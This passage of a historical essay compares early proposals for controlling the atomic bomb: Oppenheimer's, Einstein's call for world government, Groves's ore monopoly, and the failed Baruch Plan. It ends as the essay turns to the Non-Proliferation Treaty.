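The argument for defence contained a new idea about control. Oppenheimer expected that by the time serious talks began, both sides would have accumulated a vast amount of bomb material, and nobody would be able to account for all of it. He thought an agreement should allow for that uncertainty by cutting forces so far, and combining the cuts with such good defences, that any cheating would be either too large to hide or too small to matter. In 1946 he had wanted an agency that knew where all the material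 was, but by 1953 he was thinking about how to be safe without that knowledge. Negotiators still face this later problem, because estimates of Russia's weapons uranium remain uncertain.

The government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance at the end of 1953 and did not restore it after a hearing the next year. He never advised the government again. In the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, an interviewer asks him about a proposal by Senator Robert Kennedy that President Johnson open talks to halt the spread of nuclear weapons. "It's 20 years too late," Oppenheimer replies. "It should have been done the day after Trinity." Trinity was the first test of the bomb, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The film does not date the interview, but it must have taken place between January 1965, when Kennedy entered the Senate, and February 1967, when Oppenheimer died.

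The remark sounds more certain than his essays. In June 1945 he had sat on the scientific panel that advised the government to talk to its allies about the future of atomic energy before making a firm decision to use the bomb. Instead, about a week after Trinity, President Truman casually mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. In a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer called that "carrying casualness rather far," but he also wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave any hope that an earlier approach would have worked.

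## Einstein's case: only a world government should hold the bomb

Einstein never worked on the bomb, but he wrote to President Roosevelt about it six years before Hiroshima, and much of his letter concerned uranium ore. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), drafted with the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, Einstein said that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He wrote that the United States had only poor ore in moderate quantities, that Canada and the former Czechoslovakia had some good ore, and that the Belgian Congo was the most important source. Germany had taken over the Czechoslovak mines and, he understood, had stopped selling their uranium. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, speed up their experiments and pay particular attention to securing ore for the United States.

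According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), the letter to Roosevelt began with Szilard's fear that Germany would buy the uranium that the Belgians were mining in the Congo. He went to Einstein because Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium, but Einstein preferred to write to the Belgian ambassador, and Szilard turned that draft into the letter to Roosevelt. Alexander Sachs, an economist and a friend of the president, took it to the White House on 11 October 1939. By November a new advisory committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, according to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020).

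In 1939 Einstein noticed the same bottleneck, uranium ore, that Oppenheimer and his colleagues built their 1946 plan on, but he wanted one country to secure the ore before another did. He later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. After Hiroshima he argued that no country could safely own such weapons for long, and that controlling them separately from other arms would not help much.

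### Why he expected sovereign states to fight

Einstein made this argument in two Atlantic Monthly articles, both titled "Atomic War or Peace" and both told to the radio commentator Raymond Gram Swing. The first appeared in November 1945, and the New Zealand Herald reprinted it as *Control of Atomic Bomb*. The second is Einstein (1947).

Einstein's 1945 article opens by claiming that atomic energy had only made an existing problem more urgent, not created a new one. He argued that war is certain as long as sovereign nations have great power, though nobody can say when it will come. The bomb changed the number of people who would die. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of mankind but leave enough thinking people and enough books to restore civilisation. If he was right about the cause of war, controlling the bomb while leaving national armies alone does not remove the danger.

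Einstein also expected a world government to come whether or not nations agreed to one. Without an agreement, he thought, war would eventually leave a single power dominating everyone else by force. In 1947 he added that such a victor could keep its position only by militarising the human race permanently. He was therefore asking people to choose between world government by consent and by conquest. With that choice in mind, he told those who feared that a world government would become a tyranny that he feared this too, but feared another war more.

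The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Einstein did little to defend. He gave no date for the war he predicted, so no number of peaceful years could refute him. The United States and the Soviet Union remained sovereign and heavily armed until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and they never fought each other in a full-scale war. That is only one case, and they may have been lucky, but it counts against his claim that war was "certain".

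In a statement of 1 June 1948 for a meeting he could not attend, Einstein (1948) wrote that no vital problem made a conflict between the two countries unavoidable. He thought the danger came from the rivalry between armed sovereign states as such. In the 1947 article, he wrote that the struggle for power between East and West would probably go on even if every Western nation adopted socialism but kept its sovereignty.

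### What he proposed

Einstein's terms changed between the two articles, as American relations with the Soviet Union got worse.

| | 1945 article | 1947 article |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | All willing states, without the Soviet Union if it refuses |
| Constitution | One American, one Briton and one Russian negotiate it from a Soviet draft | No procedure given, but preferably a strengthened United Nations |
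| Forces | The three founders hand over all their military strength | Members keep only local police |
| Powers | Military matters, and intervention where a minority oppresses a majority | Security only, with some economic powers if experience shows a need |
| Representatives | Not specified | The people of each country elect them by secret ballot |
| Secrecy | America keeps the secret of the bomb until there is a world government | The organisation keeps no military secrets |
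| Staying out or leaving | Small states may stay out | Any state may stay out, but no member may leave |

In 1945 Einstein argued that the United States should not give the "secret" of the bomb to either the United Nations or the Soviet Union. He compared either course to handing a prospective business partner half your money at the start, when he might use it to set up a rival business. Einstein wanted the United States to announce at once that it would give the secret to a world government, and to invite the Soviet Union to write the first draft of that government's constitution. He thought this would ease the distrust the Soviets felt because the Americans and the British were keeping the secret chiefly from them.

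This talk of a secret annoyed other scientists. TIME magazine reported that they had worked hard to show that only the manufacturing process was secret, and that it would not stay secret for long. Einstein agreed that it would not. He wrote that other countries could build a bomb if they had the men, the materials and the will, and that Americans were wrong to think the expense would stop them. He argued for keeping the secret as an asset in bargaining, but also for hurrying, since it would soon be worthless. In a clarifying statement, he said that giving it away under "present anarchic conditions" would speed up the arms race.

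Einstein had more trouble with the power to intervene. He said a world government should intervene in Argentina and Spain, where a minority ruled. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union as well, but excused this by saying that Russians had no long political education and that no majority had been able to make the necessary changes. Isaacson (2007), in *Arms Control*, a chapter of his biography of Einstein, calls this a contortion. The 1947 article does not mention intervention.

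In the later article, Einstein explained more fully how the organisation would earn trust. Soviet observers could attend every session, even if their country stayed out. He accepted that a regime without military secrets might help a nation bent on conquest, but he thought that enough countries with pooled forces could take the risk. He wanted representatives elected in a free vote by secret ballot, because they would speak for peoples rather than governments. He advised against any other democratic test for membership, since it would sharpen the quarrel between the two systems, but even this one was a lot to ask of Stalin's Soviet Union.

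Einstein saw "great peril" in starting a world government without the Soviet Union. He said the new body must not be an alliance against the Soviet Union, must not penalise it for staying away and must welcome it whenever it chose to join. He was hopeful because he thought the Russians resisted what they did not want with all their skill and then adapted once it had happened, though he gave no example. His plan also conflicts with his own premise. A partial world government holding the pooled armies of the West would face an armed sovereign state outside it, and he had said that situation must end in war. He replied that such a diverse body would be less likely than a single nation to attack anyone. That may be true, but the plan also depended on the Soviet leaders believing it.

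### An American stockpile for deterrence only

Einstein wanted the United States to keep making and storing atomic bombs until a world government existed. He wrote in 1947 that the country must be able to deter an atomic attack by any other nation. He also wanted the United Nations to have bombs once it had its own armed forces. He thought both should keep the bomb only for deterrence and promise never to use it first.

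The American government had refused to make that promise unless other countries accepted its terms for international control. Einstein conceded that the refusal had some military value, because the threat might stop another country from starting a war. But he thought it made an agreement less likely, and that without one America would suffer badly once a rival had many bombs, because its industry and cities were so concentrated. He also objected on moral grounds, since the Americans had built the bomb to head off its use by Germany. He thought that keeping it as a means of political pressure was "hardly pardonable".

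Einstein did not advocate unilateral disarmament in these years. When campaigners asked him to urge American scientists to refuse weapons work, he told them that disarmament fails unless every country takes part. Early in 1950 the pacifist A. J. Muste asked him to join an appeal to delay the hydrogen bomb. He declined because no single country could stop while the competition continued. A few weeks later, in *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950), he called security through national armament "a disastrous illusion". He held both views because he regarded the stockpile as a stopgap. No world government followed, so in practice his advice amounted to national possession with a pledge against first use.

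### Where Einstein and Oppenheimer part

In September 1945 a group of scientists called for a council of nations to control atomic weapons. Einstein mistakenly thought the statement was Oppenheimer's and wrote to him. According to Isaacson, Einstein liked its sentiments but found its political recommendations "obviously inadequate", because sovereign nations would still be the highest powers. Peace required "a real governmental organization to create and enforce law on individuals", he wrote. A treaty binds governments, and the only way to enforce it against a large one is war, whereas a government can arrest an official or general who breaks its laws.

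Oppenheimer answered that other people had written the statement. He then objected to Einstein's alternative, arguing that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it is to establish a federal authority over societies with profoundly different values. Isaacson counters that the Civil War also showed the danger of lacking a secure federal authority.

Oppenheimer has the better of this, I think most readers of the two articles would agree, for a reason that Einstein supplied himself.

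The American states already shared a language, a constitution and seventy years of common government when they went to war with each other. Einstein wanted to unite countries that had far less in common, forbid them to leave and accept the risk of civil war. If a world government held atomic bombs, both sides in a civil war might have them.

By 1946 Einstein and Oppenheimer differed mainly over how to reach a world government. Oppenheimer wanted to begin with atomic energy alone, but Einstein thought small steps were dangerous, because America would keep its secret without convincing anyone of its reasons, and suspicion would grow. On 12 November 1945 Einstein (1945) complained to his friend Otto Nathan that physicists opposed secret armament but avoided the conclusion that only a world government should have military power, although he saw "an either–or in this matter".

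Einstein did not think Oppenheimer's approach would lead to a world government. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, reconstructs his view from his 1947 comments on an article by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Einstein called the American plan for atomic control, which grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, sensible and carefully worked out. But he doubted that its supervisory staff could become the nucleus of a world government, and Oppenheimer's case depends on something like that happening.

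Einstein and Oppenheimer also disagreed about who should have finished bombs. Oppenheimer opposed an international stockpile because he feared that a nation would seize it. Einstein's articles do not discuss seizure. Their closest answer is his plan to mix soldiers of different nations and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments. A mixed garrison would be less likely to hand its bombs to the local government, though it could still lose them to a larger army.

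### The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists

Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946 to educate the public about atomic weapons, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*. Einstein chaired it until the end of 1948, while Szilard did most of the organising. The other trustees included the physicist Hans Bethe and the chemists Harold Urey and Linus Pauling.

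In November 1946 the Princeton alumni magazine printed the committee's six statements of fact in *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). The scientists said that bombs would become cheap, plentiful and more destructive, that there was no military defence against them and that other nations could rediscover the American processes. They thought preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin the social order, and that atomic bombs would be used in any war and would destroy civilisation. They saw international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, the end of war as the only solution.

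World government does not appear in the list, and Oppenheimer could have signed the last statement. The committee also kept some distance from its chairman's plan. When it sent supporters a reprint of *Atomic War or Peace*, it described the article as Einstein's views and one of various proposals worth discussing. Einstein moved towards his colleagues' position on secrecy. In his first Atlantic article he had told Americans not to lose the secret, but in a fund-raising letter of January 1947 for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) he wrote that "there is no secret and there is no defense".

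### Could two rivals share a government?

Shortly before Einstein's first article appeared, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had explained why he thought a world government was out of reach. Einstein believed that one should be easier to found when only three nations had great military power, but Niebuhr (1945) argued the opposite in *The Atomic Issue*. He counted three great powers, possibly only two, and thought an international authority could more easily control ten nations of roughly equal strength. He reasoned that two powers are more deeply divided, and that each is so strong that no constitution can create enough power to restrain them both.

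Niebuhr seems right about enforcement. A government with ten equal members can call on nine of them against the tenth, but a government policing two superpowers has nobody stronger to call on. Einstein would have avoided this problem by having the great powers surrender their forces at the start. But they would do so only if they already trusted each other, and Niebuhr saw no immediate way to break the circle of mistrust. Einstein proposed to break it by inviting the Soviet Union to write the first draft, but nobody tried this. Niebuhr favoured offering to share the secret of the bomb as an act of trust, but admitted that no American government would dare to do so.

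In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, A. N. Frumkin, A. F. Ioffe and N. N. Semyonov, attacked Einstein's plan in an open letter, "Dr. Einstein's Mistaken Notions". Vavilov had been president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences since 1945 (Kojevnikov 1996). The four called world government a "flamboyant signboard for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies". They objected to a directly elected world parliament, and above all to Einstein's view that other countries could go ahead without the Soviet Union.

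In his reply Einstein told them not to blame capitalism for every social and political evil or expect socialism to cure them all. Any government can decay into tyranny, he wrote, and the danger is greater where it controls education, information and every citizen's existence as well as the army. This addressed their ideology but hardly touched Soviet fears, which he came closer to addressing in the second Atlantic article. There he called the official Soviet reasons for rejecting supranational control pretexts, and suggested that the leaders really feared for their social system. He granted that this fear might be partly justified but thought that losing the system would harm them less than staying outside a world of law, a view the leaders had little reason to share because they owed their power to that system.

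Einstein doubted that Soviet-bloc scientists could say what they thought. The news report *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report* records that in August 1948 the Polish organisers of a congress of intellectuals cut world government out of his message, and that he publicly disowned their version. The original message said that a supranational organisation must alone have "the authority to produce or possess these weapons". Meanwhile John Rankin, a congressman from Mississippi, was accusing Einstein of following the Communist line.

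Russell accepted nearly all of Einstein's premises but drew a much more dangerous conclusion. In a 1947 pamphlet that Blitz analyses, he argued that only a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent great wars. He said diplomatic pressure should force the Soviet Union to accept atomic control as a first step. If pressure failed, he thought war was inevitable sooner or later and would be less destructive if it came soon. When Russell said in a related article that the Soviet government expected to be able to win an atomic war within a few years, Einstein objected that publishing such a claim would increase the danger of a preventive war. Russell (1947) replied that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia.

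Anyone who believes that war between sovereign states is certain, and that America's lead is temporary, has an argument for fighting early. Einstein avoided that conclusion because he thought the Soviet leaders could be persuaded to join a world government. According to the letters quoted in the History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*, he wrote to the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille in 1948 that Russia should see that aggression would gain it nothing and that joining would bring advantages, and that it would then take part without compulsion. His case for a peaceful route depends on that judgement, for which he had little evidence.

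American officials tended to think Einstein naive. William Golden of the Atomic Energy Commission, who consulted him for a report to Secretary of State George Marshall, thought he had an "almost childlike hope for salvation" and had not worked out the details. Isaacson defends Einstein by arguing that he had no rosy view of human nature. When asked whether there would ever be lasting peace, Einstein had said no, because there would be war as long as there were men. He answered the charge of naivety in 1948 by saying that if world government was unrealistic, the only realistic prospect was "wholesale destruction of man by man".

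That answer shows why he thought a world government was urgently needed, but not that his plan was workable. Golden was partly right about the details. Einstein left the constitution to three negotiators in 1945, and in 1947 he admitted that his conditions for bringing in the Soviet Union were abstractions. But he saw how hard it would be to win people over, and wrote that the cause would need the emotional force of a religion.

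### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

By the mid-1950s both superpowers had the hydrogen bomb, and Russell no longer wanted to threaten the Soviet Union. In December 1954 he gave a radio talk on the danger, and the physicists Max Born and Frédéric Joliot-Curie each suggested that scientists should campaign together. Russell drafted a statement and sent it to Einstein. He learned of Einstein's death while flying from Rome to Paris. When he arrived, he found Einstein's letter agreeing to sign.

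Russell presented the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which had eleven signatories, in London on 9 July. Blitz calls it the first joint declaration by Communist and non-Communist scientists against nuclear and world war. One signatory, Joliot-Curie, belonged to the French Communist Party. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West continued to meet.

The signatories asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They said that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", but they did not ask for a world government, a world army or a transfer of the bombs to anyone else. Governments would keep their weapons until they agreed to give them up. The signatories said they would welcome an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as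 a first step, because it would reduce tension and the fear of surprise attack. In 1945 Einstein had rejected small steps because he considered them dangerous in themselves.

The omission made a broad appeal possible. Russell and his colleagues promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one side more than the other, and Moscow had opposed world government for years. Einstein had guessed in 1945 that a third of mankind would survive an atomic war, but the signatories now feared that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

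The manifesto kept one part of Einstein's old argument, calling it an illusion to hope that war could continue with modern weapons prohibited. It argued that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because a side that made none would lose to one that did. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had relied on the time a violator would need to make bombs, but the signatories did not expect a delay to help once the fighting had begun.

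## The case for an American monopoly, and the failure of the Baruch Plan

Oppenheimer and Einstein both expected the American monopoly to end within a few years, whatever the United States did. General Groves thought it could last about twenty years. If he was right, there was far less reason to hand the bomb to an international agency or a world government.

Three months before the Trinity test, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and greatly improve the chances of world peace. In January 1946 he told Congress that either there must be a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" outlawing atomic weapons, or the United States and its dependable allies must have exclusive supremacy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the early attempts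 at control, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find the same outlook among many officials who thought first of national power. These officials were less afraid of an arms race than of weakening the country through steps towards control, and they expected to win the race because war had ruined the Soviet economy.

Their strongest argument was that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. It was a closed dictatorship, and any agreement with it would depend on inspectors whom it could obstruct. Stalin could break a promise at any time, and America could not then take back the technical knowledge it had shared. America could keep the bomb without anyone's consent. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had concluded that inspection alone would fail, and someone could accept everything they wrote about inspection and still prefer a monopoly to an untried international agency.

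Some also hoped to use the monopoly in bargaining. Churchill thought the bomb could keep the Soviet Union in check. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted for a time to trade atomic cooperation for more liberal government inside the Soviet Union, but had given up the idea as hopeless by September 1945. Secretary of State Byrnes also started out as a hawk, but came to favour negotiation late in 1945, when he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Their disappointment is some evidence that the bomb was a poor bargaining tool, since both men had wanted it to work. The military argument for the monopoly still held, because a country that alone has the bomb cannot suffer an atomic attack, but it would hold only as long as the monopoly lasted.

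### Buying up the ore

Groves tried to prolong the monopoly by depriving other countries of uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust, which he chaired, to buy rights to uranium and thorium around the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project hid the cost from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. On 3 December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported how much the Trust's member nations controlled:

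| What Groves counted | Share under the Trust's nations | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of the countries then producing it | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% | Russia and Argentina |
| World supply of thorium | about 65% | Not stated |

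The 97% is a share of what mines were producing in 1945, which is a poor guide to what a determined government could extract. Groves knew that the Soviet Union had uranium, but he thought its deposits were far inferior and that it could not use them unless it completely disregarded the cost. Stalin's government wanted a bomb badly enough to do that, so the 35% was the figure that mattered. The Soviet programme also drew heavily on mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, neither of which Groves mentioned in his letter.

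Even a near-monopoly of ore would not have been enough. Groves put the minimum for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. At the World Nuclear Association's rate, 100 tonnes of natural uranium could yield about 560 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or some twenty significant quantities. A country shut out of nearly the whole world market could still find that much ore. Groves himself wrote that controlling all of the world's supply was impossible.

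The officials who supervised the Trust approved its policy all the same. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that Byrnes chaired their discussion of the letter. Groves told them that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union and that using the low-grade ore would take a revolution in extraction. He hoped to get the best foreign ore out of the ground quickly and to exhaust the deposits in the Belgian Congo within ten years. Byrnes and the others reaffirmed the aim of exclusive control of all supplies, at least until a wider international arrangement was made. Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, agreed, although in September 1944 he and the chemist James Conant had advised Stimson that the United States could not monopolise raw materials.

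### Secrecy and the Atomic Energy Act

Congress made secrecy law with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country and cut off most exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, a partner in the Manhattan Project. Borghi (2019), in *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity?*, writes that many Los Alamos scientists had fought an earlier bill that gave the military a part in running atomic energy, but found the new law's security rules draconian. Reports in February of a Soviet spy ring had helped turn public opinion towards stricter rules. Meanwhile, American delegates at the United Nations were offering to share the same knowledge in stages.

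Secrecy also damaged American planning. In January 1946 military planners chose seventeen Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 196 bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The planners did not know how many bombs existed, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. In its first years, the monopoly therefore gave the United States much less military power than most of the people relying on it believed.

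### Twenty years or four

The public was confused about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that other countries would soon build one anyway.

Expert forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last differed by a factor of five. Bush and Conant wrote in a September 1944 memorandum that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945, Groves usually estimated twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost five years after the memorandum and less than four years after Groves began giving his estimate.

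Groves's forecast of a long American monopoly was wrong because he was too confident about ore, and secrecy made the error hard to correct. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he treated the buying programme as a state secret, so he could not give it as a reason for his forecast and hardly anyone could challenge him. The public assumed that Groves, who had the most secret information, must have the best estimate. Security rules had already kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from pressing their view that the Soviet Union could get good ore. Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves.

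Officials also thought a bomb programme would cost more than the ruined Soviet Union could afford, a mistake they could have spotted without secret information. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was about fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. A Soviet project of the same size, spread over four years, would have taken less than 2% of national output a year. A dictatorship could impose that on a hungry country, though it would be a heavy burden.

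An attack on Soviet plants might have prolonged the monopoly, and Russell's argument for frightening Russia tended to support one. American officials never fully explored such schemes, partly because the public disliked the idea of preventive war. The monopoly did little to restrain Soviet policy while it lasted. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, observes that the bomb was too powerful to use in the political struggles of those years. Communist governments took over much of eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Stalin might have gone further if America had not had the bomb, but that is hard to show.

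### What Baruch changed

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month. Truman made Bernard Baruch the American delegate in March 1946. Baruch, who was 75, said he did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

Baruch kept most of the report's structure, including the international Authority. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, counts enforcement as his one major change. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch made it central. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance. He listed five offences, including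 possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

This conflicted with the veto. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block action against any country, including itself. Baruch wanted to deny the veto to any country that broke the atomic treaty. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debate.

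Baruch's critics thought he was fighting over a formality when he opposed the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the United Nations would already have broken down. The Canadian delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, said that using force against a great power means war, whether that power resists by fighting or by veto. They were right that removing the veto would not have made it easier to enforce the treaty against a great power. But giving up the veto would have weakened the Soviet Union politically, because it was usually outvoted and relied on the veto for protection.

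Zaidi and Dafoe find a second large change in how the plan treated industry. The board had wanted the Authority to do all the mining and refining. Baruch spoke instead of bringing uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", with controls that would depend on local conditions and interfere as little as possible with existing companies. Borghi reports that Baruch and Byrnes both sat on the board of Newmont Mining, which had large stakes in uranium mines. Whatever Baruch's motive, the change weakened the "red light" in the original proposal, because a privately run mine could now be lawful.

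### Ban first or control first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty of his own. The text, available at the Marxists Internet Archive, is barely two pages long and does not provide for inspectors. He separately proposed a committee to work out methods of control later.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | Every member promises not to make or use atomic weapons |
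| Existing bombs | America disposes of them once control is working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority manages them | Governments keep them |
| Punishment | The treaty sets penalties in advance | Each government passes its own laws within six months |
| Veto | Does not protect violators | Remains |

Baruch and Gromyko both wanted a world in which no nation had the bomb, but they disagreed over who should take the first risk. Baruch said that earlier treaties which simply renounced a weapon had failed, and that America would stop making bombs only when controls were working effectively. Gromyko argued the opposite in a February 1947 speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said that a full system of control would take a long time to design and that the ban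 need not wait for it. Governments had already banned the use of poison gas, and he thought the case against a weapon meant for cities was even stronger.

Each order would have stripped one side of its main protection before the other gave up anything comparable. Gromyko's would have taken away America's bombs, and Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written in 1948 as the talks were ending, Shils thought that Soviet leaders saw the exclusion of foreign observers as one of their most important defences.

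The risks were still unequal. America could have rebuilt its bombs, since it would have kept its plants and the people who knew how to use them. According to an article in the Bulletin of the IAEA, the stockpile was also too small for the American government to have hidden a significant number of bombs. Gromyko's draft was therefore less dangerous to the United States than American officials believed, but it gave them no way to discover the Soviet Union's secret programme.

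### The vote of December 1946

Gromyko said in July that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in separate parts". A week later he told the commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Soviet scientists nevertheless joined that autumn in a unanimous report that found control technically feasible. In October, when delegates discussed a world inventory of uranium, Gromyko said that national control would be sufficient.

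Stalin's papers help explain what happened next. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes a letter of 12 October in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

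Baruch distrusted the shift and pressed for a vote before the end of the year. Several delegations that supported him wanted him to be more flexible. Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain said he had wondered whether different wording on the veto might have won over everyone. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including Baruch's veto clause, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in a New York Herald Tribune story reprinted as *1946*, called the veto over punishments the only major difference left. Gromyko had conceded that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

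The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. By then the disagreement had widened. In February Gromyko had proposed twelve amendments, one of which implied that he accepted international management of existing plants, but on 5 March he attacked management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In June he offered periodic inspection by an international staff, with special inspections if a violation was suspected. The inspectors would normally visit only plants that governments had declared. Shils thought the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already rejected this kind of inspection, but he also thought the majority should have explored it further before turning it down in August. The commission reported a deadlock in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, soon after the Soviet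 test.

### Why the talks failed

Before the talks began, Oppenheimer expected Baruch's terms to make them fail. According to Lilienthal's journal, he predicted that Russia would use its veto, that Americans would take this as proof of warlike intentions and that people who wanted the country on a war footing would benefit. Borghi agrees that Baruch's amendments effectively doomed the negotiations. They certainly made agreement harder. Baruch had told the public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to retreat.

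But the Soviet delegation also rejected parts of the plan that Baruch had inherited, including international management of the plants and an international survey of uranium, both of which were central to Oppenheimer's proposal. The Soviets would probably have rejected these even without Baruch's changes. Relations were worse in March 1947 than a year earlier, though, so this does not prove that Stalin would have refused the original report in the spring of 1946.

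Stalin's wish for a bomb is a better explanation. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko was looking back after forty years, and a government can start a weapons programme and still be willing to trade it away. Even so, he had been the chief Soviet negotiator, and he was not flattering his own side.

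His remark also suggests why Stalin might have refused even a generous offer. Baruch's order of steps gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden veto, because it could have abandoned the process partway and lost little. If the treaty had then collapsed, America could have made bombs again within months, while the Soviet Union would have needed years, having stopped work before it had one. No timetable could fully remove that advantage, because the Americans would still know how to make a bomb, but Stalin could remove it by building his own.

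Secrecy explains the American side of the failure better than the Soviet side. Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades. They might have bargained harder for a deal if they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. But an accurate forecast did not always make people willing to compromise. Bush expected a short monopoly and still endorsed the attempt to corner the world's ore. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks.

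Wu faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. That seems right, although the causes were not equally important. Better terms might have helped if Stalin had not been determined to have a bomb, but given that he was, they would mainly have made the Soviet refusal more embarrassing.

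This judgement could be tested against Soviet records from March to June 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was public and Baruch had not yet changed it. Baruch's terms mattered a great deal if Stalin or his advisers considered slowing the bomb programme in return for something like the report, and much less if they dismissed it or never discussed it. Shils suspected that they had not studied it carefully, because Gromyko was unprepared to discuss its substance in June. Most of the papers the Wilson Center published come from the last three months of 1946, after the Soviet Union had rejected the American plan. They show Stalin and Molotov improving the Soviet position in public while work on the bomb continued.

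## The case for stopping at five: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its controls

When the United Nations talks on atomic control stopped in 1949, two countries had the bomb, and by 1960 four did. Governments still spoke of abolishing it, but diplomats turned to the smaller problem of keeping more countries from getting it. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids every other member to have the bomb. National governments keep the plants that Oppenheimer wanted an international agency to own, and inspectors monitor the plants.

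The plants began to spread before the treaty existed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme under which the United States helped other countries to build reactors. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody used its help for weapons. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, in a 1976 essay reprinted with Sokolski's commentary *Timely Warnings Still*, quotes Oppenheimer's complaint that the programme had no "firm connection with atomic disarmament". The 1946 plan had offered nations atomic power in return for some of their sovereignty, but Atoms for Peace provided it without that condition.

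### Ireland asks for a first step

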